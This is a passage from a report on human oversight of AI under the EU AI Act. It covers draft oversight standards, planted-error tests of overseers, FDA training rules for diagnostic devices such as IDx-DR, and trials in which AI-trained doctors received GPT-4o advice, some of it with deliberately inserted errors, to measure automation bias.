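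The draft is still active, although DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, marks an English-only edition from June as withdrawn. DIN published a German and English edition of the same European draft on 11 September, with comments due by 11 November, so it seems to have replaced one edition with the other. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) also marks the English-only edition of the EN 18286 draft as withdrawn, yet that standard now applies.

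The standards' lateness is a more serious problem. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts. iTeh Standards' catalogue record, *AI Risk Management*, gives 7 May 2026 as the start of the comment stage for prEN 18228 and 30 March 2027 as its planned publication date. That would leave eight months for the Commission to review the standard and for providers to adapt before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

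### What the oversight draft covers

The second draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN published the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Oversight was previously covered in Part 1 of the same series, and prEN 18228 still cites Part 1 for it, so the drafts will need to be made consistent.

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft's public table of contents, gives clause titles and page numbers but none of the requirements. The draft's term for an overseer is "designated person".

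| Clause title | What is at stake in the hiring system | What the title leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2 Reaction timeframe | A manager may have days to correct a score before the rejection goes out | Whether providers must measure how long overseers take |
| 5.2.5 Overload and conflict | In an eight-hour day, a manager can hear at most 24 recordings of 20 minutes | Whether there is a maximum workload, and what kind of conflict is meant |
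| 5.4.1 Conditions for deployer-implemented measures and documentation | The provider tells employers to have managers listen whenever the audio warning appears | When a provider may rely on such an instruction |
| 5.4.2 Limitations on residual risk | Some wrong scores get past both the audio check and the manager | What the limit is, and whether it is a number |
| 5.5.2 Testing for automation bias | A manager hears a good answer and follows the low score anyway | Whether the test needs real users, and what result is good enough |
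| 5.6.2 Training material for designated persons | Managers need to know when a score of 31 percent is unreliable | Whether anyone must check that the material works |

Clause 5.4.2 could matter most because it is in the section on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. If it limits how much risk a provider may hand over this way, it would settle much of the argument about how much expertise a provider may assume. A requirement only to document that risk would leave the argument unresolved.

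The clauses on automation bias awareness and testing together take up less than a page, since they share page 21 with the start of the next topic. That is hardly enough room for an experimental protocol, so a provider would probably have to design its own test.

The clause on instructions for use might help employers. When oversight was still in Part 1, the German engineering association VDE expected the standard to cover the competence that instructions should require of overseers. An employer could then compare its managers with a written profile instead of guessing what "necessary competence" means in Article 26. The contents list does not confirm that the draft still covers this, since the only clause title that mentions competency is about people who review matches from remote biometric identification.

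### Checklists or experiments

Whatever the final wording of the standards, someone has to check compliance. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments. They returned to the subject in 2026 in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*.

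With a checklist, an auditor ticks off items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training, has been told about automation bias, and has a stop button. This is cheap, and every company faces the same questions. But the items largely repeat Article 14, and a tick beside "adequate training" shows only that a course took place, not that the manager can now find a bad transcript. Adding detail doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor could keep asking about particular skills, the maximum length of a shift, and so on, with no natural place to stop.

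In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. This measures performance, but it requires people who know how to run and interpret user studies, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since an update to the AI or a change of staff could invalidate the earlier result.

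Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, small firms cannot tell whether they comply and may avoid AI altogether, and that almost any arrangement can pass because a company can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible.

Under this proposal, a manager who clicks "accept" all day can still produce a perfectly clear checklist. It would be better to include test results on the checklist, so that the auditor would ask how many known errors the overseers caught in the last test and how many correct outputs they wrongly overrode.

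### A test with planted errors

Suppose the hiring system's provider collects 2,000 recordings whose scores experts have checked. 1,900 of the scores are correct and 100 are wrong, the same 5 percent error rate as in the earlier example. The applicants are invented or come from hiring rounds that ended long ago, so nobody loses a job because of the test. Managers review the recordings without knowing which scores are wrong.

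They catch 80 of the 100 errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 80 percent, but another 100 errors might have given 76 or 85. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of errors and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 80 catches out of 100, this gives a range of about 71 to 87 percent, so a provider that had promised a catch rate of at least 75 percent would not yet have shown it.

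The formula treats the 100 reviews as independent, but they are not if a few people did all of them. Suppose five managers each saw 20 of the errors and caught 19, 18, 17, 14 and 12. If each manager's rate counts as a single observation, the 95 percent interval for the average runs from about 62 to 98 percent. An employer that only wants to know about these five can use the formula's narrower range, but a provider needs the wider one to claim that managers at other firms would do as well. Testing more managers would narrow the interval much more than giving the same five more recordings.

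How managers handle the 1,900 correct scores matters as much as how they handle the 100 wrong ones, because a manager who rejects every score has a catch rate of 100 percent. Gaube and colleagues make the same point in their most demanding version of effective oversight, which requires people to correct the system's errors, leave its good outputs alone, and do better together with the AI than either would separately. In this test, managers who correct 80 errors reduce the total number of errors only if they spoil fewer than 80 of the 1,900 correct scores, or 4.2 percent. If they spoil 38, or 2 percent, the total falls from 100 errors to 58. The interval for the false override rate is then about 1.5 to 2.7 percent, well below the break-even point.

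A smaller test with 100 wrong and 100 correct scores could not establish this. If managers wrongly changed 2 of the 100 correct scores, the confidence interval for that error rate would run from about 0.6 to 7 percent, so the review might be helping or doing harm. Managers would probably also check more carefully in the test, where they find an error in every second recording, than at work, where they find one in twenty.

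The full test takes 667 hours of listening (2,000 recordings of 20 minutes each), or more than three weeks for each of the five managers. The provider can save most of that time by telling managers to review only recordings with poor sound. In the earlier example, 30 percent of the scores for those recordings were wrong, so about 333 of them would contain 100 errors and take 111 hours to listen to.

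A low catch rate does not by itself prove automation bias, because the managers might have misjudged the same interviews without any AI. To tell whether the scores caused the mistakes, the provider needs a comparison group of managers who hear the same recordings without scores. Suppose all 100 wrong scores were too low, and managers who saw them turned down 20 of these good applicants. If the comparison group turned down 15, the scores account for only 5 of the 20 mistakes, and a course on automation bias would not address the other 15.

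Where the test takes place also matters, because managers who can detect errors in a quiet room with unlimited time may not detect them, or act on them, under their usual workload and targets. A provider can run the first kind of test, but only the employer can run a test during ordinary work. Neither can plant an error where people disagree about the right answer, as with the shortlist whose fairness depended on one more interview.

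### Finding out why overseers miss errors

An employer cannot tell what to fix from a catch rate of 60 percent. The framework that Gaube and colleagues developed from a research seminar in 2025 helps because it splits oversight into monitoring and intervention and lists what each depends on. Monitoring depends on the three conditions from the hiring example: having the information, noticing the cue and interpreting it correctly. Each failure needs a different remedy. If managers cannot open the recording, the provider has to change the product. If they overlook the cue, a clearer screen may help as much as a training course. If they misread it, they may need clear standards for what counts as a problem, or feedback on past decisions.

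Intervention has two conditions:

- **Capability:** the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, understands the situation, and can coordinate with others who share the job.
- **Feasibility:** a suitable intervention exists and is practical at that moment, given the effort, the cost and the time left.

Training mainly improves one of these, the overseer's skill, so an employer that responds to every bad result with more training will sometimes address the wrong cause.

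The framework also assigns some oversight to people other than the manager. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. For example, a manager can correct bad transcripts one by one, but someone else has to fix the transcription system.

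Gaube and colleagues turned all this into a template for documenting an oversight arrangement and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that the template revealed hidden risks and dependencies, but they did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. An employer that tested them separately would miss this risk, because each would know that nobody else was checking.

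## Medical devices: training as part of an approved product

Medical device makers already have to do some of what the draft AI standards propose. Before selling certain products, they must write a training course and test whether people who have taken it can use the device. The provider is called a manufacturer in device law, and the deployer is usually a hospital or doctor's office.

### The older text behind Article 9(5)

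Annex I of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation contains its general safety requirements. Section 4 sets out the risk control hierarchy, and section 5 deals with use errors, which are mistakes in operating a device. Article 9(5) of the AI Act follows both sections so closely that its drafters must have worked from them.

| | Medical Device Regulation, Annex I, sections 4 and 5 | AI Act, Article 9(5) |
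|---|---|---|
| Design | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and development |
| Protection | Where appropriate, protection measures, including alarms if necessary | Where appropriate, mitigation and control measures |
| Information and training | Information for safety and, where appropriate, training to users | Information under Article 13 and, where appropriate, training to deployers |
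| Users' knowledge | Consider the technical knowledge, experience, education, training and use environment of intended users | Give due consideration to the technical knowledge, experience, education and training to be expected by the deployer, and the presumable context of use |

One difference is that training under device law goes to users, such as the nurse who holds the probe, while training under the AI Act goes to the organisation that employs the nurse.

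The other difference is that Section 5 ends its list of user characteristics with a parenthesis that the AI Act leaves out, "design for lay, professional, disabled or other users". This affects how much expertise a provider may assume, because the parenthesis makes users' knowledge something that device manufacturers have to design around. A manufacturer of blood glucose meters for home use, for example, has to make a meter that a patient with poor eyesight can read. The comparison favours the stricter reading of Article 9(5), since it would be odd to copy a rule about design nearly word for word in order to reverse it. It doesn't settle the matter, though, and a provider could argue that the legislator left the parenthesis out on purpose, to let providers rely on trained customers.

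### How a manufacturer tests a training course

ISO 14971, the risk management standard, requires manufacturers to verify that they have implemented each risk control measure and that it is effective. Unlike a safety valve, which an engineer can test on a bench, a warning or training course has to be tested with people. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, provides the method.

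Under IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer describes the intended users and identifies the tasks that could cause harm if done incorrectly. It then watches representative users carry out those tasks with the finished device. A manufacturer that relies on information for safety has to show that users can perceive and understand that information and use it to operate the device correctly. If the device needs special training, the manufacturer plans what training the test participants get and how much time passes between the training and the test.

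Because people forget, the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends giving test participants the same training as real customers and then letting some time pass before the test. It accepts a gap of an hour in some cases and suggests a day or more in others. Even a day is short compared with the working life of a device, and a nurse may first encounter a rare fault months after training.

These tests are also small. The FDA asks for at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, which is enough to find many of the mistakes people make but too few to measure how often they make them. If one trained user in ten makes a particular mistake, the chance that none of 15 participants makes it is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent. If all 15 perform a task correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 percent, since that rate would produce 15 successes in a row about one time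 in twenty.

Neither standard requires an untrained comparison group, so a manufacturer can show that trained people manage the task and still not know whether they needed the training.

### IDx-DR: an eye examination without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, best if they find it early, but fewer than half of American diabetes patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx-DR, made by the company IDx, moves the examination to the family doctor's office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. No doctor interprets the photographs. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

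The FDA put the product in class II, its middle risk class, and attached "special controls", which are conditions for one type of device. FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) wrote them into federal regulations as 21 CFR 886.1100, so they also bind later products of the same type. The text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of those regulations, has several conditions that concern users. The manufacturer must provide

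- a training program on how to acquire and process good images,
- human factors testing "that evaluates the effect of the training program on user performance",
- clinical data on how far the results vary with the user and the camera, and
- labelling that describes how user training affects the device's performance.

This is much more specific than Article 9(5), which mentions training but does not separately require anyone to measure its effect. An applicant cannot meet the FDA's condition with only a slide deck and an attendance list. But the FDA regulation sets no minimum hours or pass mark, and its conditions apply to the manufacturer. If a clinic hires a new assistant a year after buying the device, the regulation does not require the clinic to send that assistant on the course.

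### What four hours of training achieved

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial on which the FDA partly based its decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. The operators were existing staff who had to declare that they had never photographed eyes. They took one four-hour course on how to take the pictures, improve them if the software rejected them, and submit them for analysis. They got no further training during the trial.

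The software helped the operators by checking within seconds whether the four photographs were sharp, well exposed and centred on the right part of the retina. If they were not, the operator tried again, up to three attempts in all. If the third attempt also failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had three more attempts.

Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same patients, and three experienced readers at a specialised centre graded them without seeing the AI's results. The centre completed its grading for 852 patients. For 819 of them (96.1 percent), the operators had taken images the AI could use. Almost 65 percent of patients needed only one round of photographs, and just under a quarter needed the drops.

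The trial measured accuracy by sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. Sensitivity was 87.2 percent, against a target of 85 percent, and specificity was 90.7 percent, against a target of 82.5 percent. The specificity figure includes a correction because the trial deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true value may lie below the target. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75 percent.

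IDx funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from accessing the results until the end. This removes the most obvious way for a sponsor to influence them.

Four hours of training were enough for beginners to operate this device, but it is less clear how much of their success came from the course. The software rejected the first round of photographs for more than a third of patients, and without that check many of those photographs might have been used for diagnosis. In the risk control hierarchy, the quality check is a protective measure, like a block on scores from inaudible recordings, and the course taught operators how to respond to it. Separating the effect of the course from that of the check would require comparing operators with different amounts of training, which this trial did not do.

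There are also signs that, after four hours of training, the clinic staff still took poorer photographs than experts. A nearly identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the drop from that figure: the experts' reference photographs were of higher quality than the staff's, the reference images were more demanding, and the group of patients was less selective. It is not known how much each contributed.

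### Heart ultrasound by nurses

Performing an ultrasound of the heart takes more manual skill than photographing the eye, since tilting the probe slightly can lose the image. Caption Guidance, software from Caption Health, analyses the image as it appears and gives the operator instructions for moving the probe.

In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms*, Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021) tested the algorithm with eight nurses who had no experience of ultrasound. After a short introduction and some practice scans, each nurse examined 30 patients, 240 in total. Five expert cardiologists then judged whether the recordings were good enough to answer basic clinical questions. The recordings were good enough in 237 patients (98.8 percent) to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and to check for fluid around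 the heart. They were good enough in 222 patients (92.5 percent) to assess the size of the right ventricle.

The nurses did not scan anyone without the software, so this study doesn't separate the effect of the guidance from that of practice either. *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Stanford on whether such software improves the images that untrained clinicians acquire. A trial of that kind varies the software, but researchers would have to vary the training course to find out what it contributes. Course length already differs a good deal between studies. In *Artificial intelligence in breaking the learning curve for echocardiography* (2026), nine novices had eight hours of training before they scanned 159 patients with AI guidance.

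The FDA authorised Caption Guidance in February 2020 and published the conditions for this type of device five years later, in *Classification of the Radiological Acquisition and/or Optimization Guidance System* (2025). The manufacturer must document a training program and submit a usability report "demonstrating the effectiveness of that training program on user performance". This is a little stricter than the rule for eye screening, which requires a test of the training's effect but does not specify what the result must be. The requirement is also listed under design verification and validation, alongside the technical description and the clinical tests. The FDA thus treats the training as part of the product, and an application is incomplete if the manufacturer cannot show that the training works.

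The labelling must include the course content, a description of the intended users, and a warning that only qualified medical professionals may interpret the images.

### Who notices a wrong diagnosis?

The training in both cases taught users to acquire images, and both studies support the claim that beginners can learn this quickly with help from software. Neither study measured whether trained users notice when the AI's diagnosis is wrong.

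This gap is mostly harmless in heart ultrasound. The software guides the nurse's hand, and a cardiologist reviews the recording and makes the diagnosis. An error in the guidance tends to produce a bad picture, which the cardiologist can recognise and reject.

In its trial, IDx-DR gave the wrong answer for 90 of the 819 patients (11 percent), with 65 false alarms and 25 missed cases. Patients with false alarms are referred to an eye specialist, who will find that they have little or no disease. The 25 patients with missed disease would go home with a reassuring result. Almost none of these missed cases would be caught in the doctor's office, because the assistant who took the photographs has learned to focus a camera, not to read a retina, and more hours of the same course would not change that.

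The FDA accepted this because it judged the system's performance good enough. That judgment is defensible because the system found 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so most of the cases it missed were less urgent, and because many patients would otherwise get no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard. In such a product, the safeguard is the device's tested accuracy, and training only ensures that the device gets images like those in the test.

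An operator could still prevent some harm without interpreting retinal images. The software returned no result for 33 of the 852 patients, and 10 of those had the disease. If the clinic refers everyone without a result to a specialist, 183 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 88 percent, get a referral. If it sends them home, the share falls to 83 percent. The trial also excluded people who reported blurred vision, floaters or persistent loss of vision, so its accuracy figures do not apply to them. An assistant who asks about these symptoms can refer such patients whatever the software reports. These are limits of the system, like the effect of poor sound on the hiring scores, and a four-hour course could cover them in a few minutes. However, the course that 21 CFR 886.1100 requires is about images, and a manufacturer could pass the human factors test without checking whether operators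 ask about symptoms.

### When a doctor's judgment takes software out of device law

By contrast, US law exempts some software for doctors from device regulation. It presumes that users can work with the software instead of requiring evidence that they can.

The exemption dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 and covers clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The software must meet four criteria. It may not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out IDx-DR. It must work with medical information such as patient records or treatment guidelines, and it must support or provide recommendations to a professional. The fourth criterion, which concerns the user's knowledge, is described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The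 software must be intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Suppose a program recommends a drug and displays the guideline and laboratory values behind the recommendation. A doctor can check whether the values are current and whether the guideline fits the patient. If the program also meets the other criteria, the FDA does not review it, and no special control requires a training course or a test of that course.

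The criterion concerns what the software is *intended* to enable, so a manufacturer can satisfy it through design and labelling, without showing that doctors actually review the basis for the software's recommendations or catch errors when they do. A company therefore has to test its training if its users are beginners, but may not have to test anything if they are physicians, even though physicians also sometimes follow wrong AI advice.

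EU law is stricter. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device in a class that requires an outside assessment, even if a doctor is free to disagree with it. If the software uses AI, this also makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

### Automation bias in the FDA's guidance

In its 2022 guidance interpreting the four criteria, the FDA considered automation bias under the third, which concerns whether software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it. According to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note*, the FDA looked at time pressure and the level of automation, since a doctor is more likely to defer to a single specific answer than to a list of options. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* reports that the FDA included time pressure because users have too little time in an emergency to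 consider other information. Software that gave one specific answer or supported urgent decisions therefore counted as a device, even if its output was well explained.

Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that these conditions had no basis in the statute and held back useful products. The objection has some merit, since the Cures Act mentions neither automation bias nor urgency, and a list of five options is of little use to a doctor when only one is medically sensible.

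The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued the version now in force, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment on the January revision and calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, though the document does not specifically mention AI.

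Lawyers differ on what the FDA did with automation bias. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed the discussion of automation and time pressure, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) treats it as having moved to the fourth criterion. The National Law Review's account reconciles the two. The FDA deleted most of the passage under the third criterion, but under the fourth it now considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it assesses whether a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. At least one sentence of the old rule on urgent decisions remains under the third criterion, possibly by mistake.

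| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Where automation bias belongs | Third criterion: does the software support or replace judgment? | Fourth criterion: can the professional review the basis? |
| Urgent decisions | Software is a device | Urgency counts against independent review, though part of the old rule remains |
| A single recommendation | Software is a device | The FDA does not plan to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |

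Time and automation fit better under the fourth criterion, which is about whether a doctor can check a recommendation, because they affect the doctor's ability to do so. But the change replaces a fixed rule with a judgment that manufacturers make first. A company that sells a tool for emergency departments can now argue that its explanation is short enough to read in a minute. The guidance does not require the company to test the tool with emergency doctors by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many they follow.

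### How much of the AI Act will apply to devices

A European manufacturer of diagnostic AI must comply with both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, and much of the paperwork overlaps. The Digital Omnibus addressed this with a new Article 2(13), which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its comparison of the old and new texts. The article covers high-risk AI in products under certain EU safety laws, including the one on medical devices. For these systems, the Commission may limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, but only if the product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty does and the overall level of protection does not fall.

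Article 2(13) can exempt devices only through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission has to specify the systems, the duties and the extent of each limitation in these acts. The deadline is 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices.

The Commission could let manufacturers comply with Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation instead of Article 9(5) of the AI Act with little loss of protection. The two provisions cover the same matters, and manufacturers who follow IEC 62366-1 already test their instructions on users.

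The Commission may also limit the duties in Article 14, but device law has no general equivalent to them. Device law aims to prevent use errors. It has no general rule that a person must be able to understand, question and override a diagnosis, and it does not mention automation bias. A radiologist who operates a program perfectly but accepts its wrong answer has not made a use error in the ordinary sense. If the Commission treated usability testing as equivalent to human oversight, it would replace a duty about detecting errors with one about operating the device. The second condition of Article 2(13) should prevent that.

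Such limits cannot apply to the employer's duties, because Article 26 is not on the list. A hospital that uses a high-risk diagnostic system will still have to appoint a competent overseer, even if the manufacturer's duties shrink. It is unclear who that would be for a system like IDx-DR, which is meant for offices where nobody can read a retina. The clinic could appoint the assistant and limit the job to what an assistant can judge, such as poor images, missing results and patients with symptoms. Or it could have an eye specialist regularly check a sample of the photographs the software cleared, and only this arrangement would find any of the cases the software missed.

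## Physicians trained in AI who received wrong advice: three trials in Pakistan

The studies of eye screening and heart ultrasound did not show whether trained users notice a wrong diagnosis. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, and his colleagues have come closer to testing this. By June 2026 they had reported three randomised trials of doctors who had all taken a course on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In two of the trials, they planted errors in the AI's advice.

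These doctors were better prepared than most overseers of AI systems are likely to be. They had medical degrees, and in at least two of the trials they received 20 hours of training that covered the AI's mistakes as well as its uses. If expertise and training together make people reliable at catching AI errors, these doctors should have caught most of them.

### What trained doctors gained from GPT-4o

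*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the first trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The doctors came from several medical institutions and took part online or in person. To be eligible, they needed at least 10 hours of instruction with hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating the AI's output. According to LUMS, all of them completed 20 hours, including how to recognise the AI's mistakes.

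After the course, the researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups. One could consult OpenAI's model GPT-4o as well as the usual resources. The other could use the research database PubMed, Google without its AI summaries, or any other resource that wasn't an LLM. Everyone had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient.

For each vignette, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) gives the registered scoring plan. Each plausible diagnosis earned 1 point, plus up to 2 points for the findings that supported it and up to 2 for the findings against it. The choice of the most likely diagnosis and each next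 step also earned up to 2 points each, for a maximum of 23 if the reviewers scored each diagnosis separately. The score therefore mainly measured how well the doctors set out their reasoning, and only slightly whether they got the diagnosis right.

Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4 percent on average, compared with 42.6 percent for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

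According to the preprint, 60 doctors enrolled in the trial and 58 completed it. This explains why the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning Among LLM-Trained Medical Doctors*, gives 60 participants, while LUMS, describing the version published in *Nature Health*, gives 58. The two missing doctors cannot account for the result. Even if both had been in a GPT-4o group of 30 and had scored zero, that group's average would have fallen only to about 67 percent.

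GPT-4o on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a chatbot can easily write out complete lists of findings, while a doctor with five more cases to do may not. LUMS reports that the doctors still outperformed the AI in 31 percent of cases. According to Qazi, these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Human overseers are meant to catch such cases, but on average the doctors lost more points by departing from the AI than they gained.

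### Why the American trial does not isolate the effect of training

An earlier trial in the United States was much less encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with 50 doctors from three academic medical centres. The doctors received no training in prompting, and 14 of them had used an LLM once or never. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in advance. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and doctors without it scored 74 percent.

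The American and Pakistani trials don't establish that training explains why the Pakistani doctors gained a lot from the model and the American doctors gained almost nothing. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting may help, and the Pakistani preprint presents its result as evidence of a critical need for AI education. But both groups in Pakistan took the course and neither group in the United States did, so each trial measures the effect of access to the model on one kind of doctor. Comparing the results would show the effect of training only if the trials were otherwise alike, and they differed in nearly everything else.

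| | United States | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Doctors | 50 | 58 |
| AI training | None provided | 20 hours for both groups |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
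| Model alone | 92% (median) | About 83% |

The comparison is difficult mainly because the two groups had such different scores without the model. The Pakistani doctors scored 43 percent and the Americans 74, so the Pakistani doctors had much more to gain from the same advice. Even with training and GPT-4o, they scored slightly lower than the untrained Americans did without AI, though different cases or stricter reviewers could also explain that.

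A better argument for training is that access to AI closed more of the gap between the doctors and the AI in Pakistan than in the United States. In Pakistan, GPT-4o alone scored about 39 points higher than the doctors without it, and access closed about 70 percent of that gap. In the United States, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher, and access closed only about an eighth of the gap. The course may explain the difference, but so may the newer model, another year of chatbots in everyday life, or the greater willingness of less confident doctors to accept advice.

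The American result is uncertain. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial's confidence interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The review also lists possible reasons why the doctors gained so little, such as writing poor prompts, sticking to a first impression and dismissing correct suggestions, and notes that the trial tested none of them. Goh and colleagues looked separately at doctors who used LLMs more than once a month. These doctors gained 5 points, but the interval ran from −7 to 16, so the result is weak evidence on whether experience helps.

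Doctors can also match a good model's scores either by learning to judge its suggestions well or by simply accepting more of them. Both produce high scores as long as most of the advice is right.

### Three wrong recommendations out of six

To test whether trained doctors judged advice or simply accepted it, Qazi's team deliberately gave some of them wrong advice. The trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

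Every doctor had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could look at a GPT-4o recommendation for each one. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for 22 doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other 22. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Using the advice was optional, and all the doctors could also consult conventional sources.

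Doctors who received unmodified advice scored 84.9 percent on average, compared with 73.3 percent for those who received the errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was somewhat larger for choosing the most likely diagnosis, where accuracy was 90.5 percent with unmodified advice and 76.1 percent with the errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

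The diagnosis also carries the most weight in the overall score, so these two findings are not independent. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), an April registration of the same trial, still gave the most likely diagnosis 2 points, but the MedPath entry raises this to 18. If each of the three diagnoses can earn 1 point for being plausible, 1 for the findings in its favour and 1 for those against it, and each next step earns 1, the maximum is 30 points and the most likely diagnosis accounts for 60 percent of it. The fall of 18.3 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy then explains about 11 of the 14 percentage points lost overall. The new weighting makes sense for a trial about following wrong diagnoses, but it means that the higher score here (84.9 percent, compared with 71.4 percent in the earlier trial) does not show that the doctors had improved.

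### The effect in the three altered cases

The averages cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. In the other three, both groups saw the same advice and had no obvious reason to score differently. With D for the average difference over six cases, and W and C for the differences in the cases with wrong and unmodified advice,

D = (3W + 3C) / 6

If the groups scored equally on the three unaltered cases, the difference between them on the three altered cases is twice the average difference over all six. The 14.0-point difference then becomes 28 points, and the 18.3-point difference in diagnostic accuracy becomes about 37. These are estimates, because the preprint's abstract gives no separate results for the altered cases.

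C may not be exactly zero. A doctor who spots one planted error may start to distrust the correct recommendations too, so some of the loss would fall in the unmodified cases and the estimate for W would be too high. On the other hand, about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the other 30 percent never opened the advice, it could not have misled them, and the loss among those who did open it would be closer to 40 points than to 28.

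Some of this loss comes from the lack of correct advice rather than from automation bias. The doctors with planted errors received wrong advice and also went without the correct advice that the others had. Suppose that doctors score 90 percent on a case with correct advice, 75 percent with none and 62 percent with wrong advice. The trial would record a loss of 28 points, but the wrong advice would have caused only 13 of them. The other 15 would come from not having the correct advice. Measuring the two effects separately requires a third group without AI, just as the hiring software's provider would need managers who hear the recordings without scores. The preprint attributes the whole difference to automation bias, which the trial's design cannot support.

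Even so, the result is hard to explain without some automation bias. The doctors had about 12 minutes per case and conventional sources at hand, and the errors were chosen so that trained doctors could recognise them. Many still gave worse final answers than colleagues who saw the correct version.

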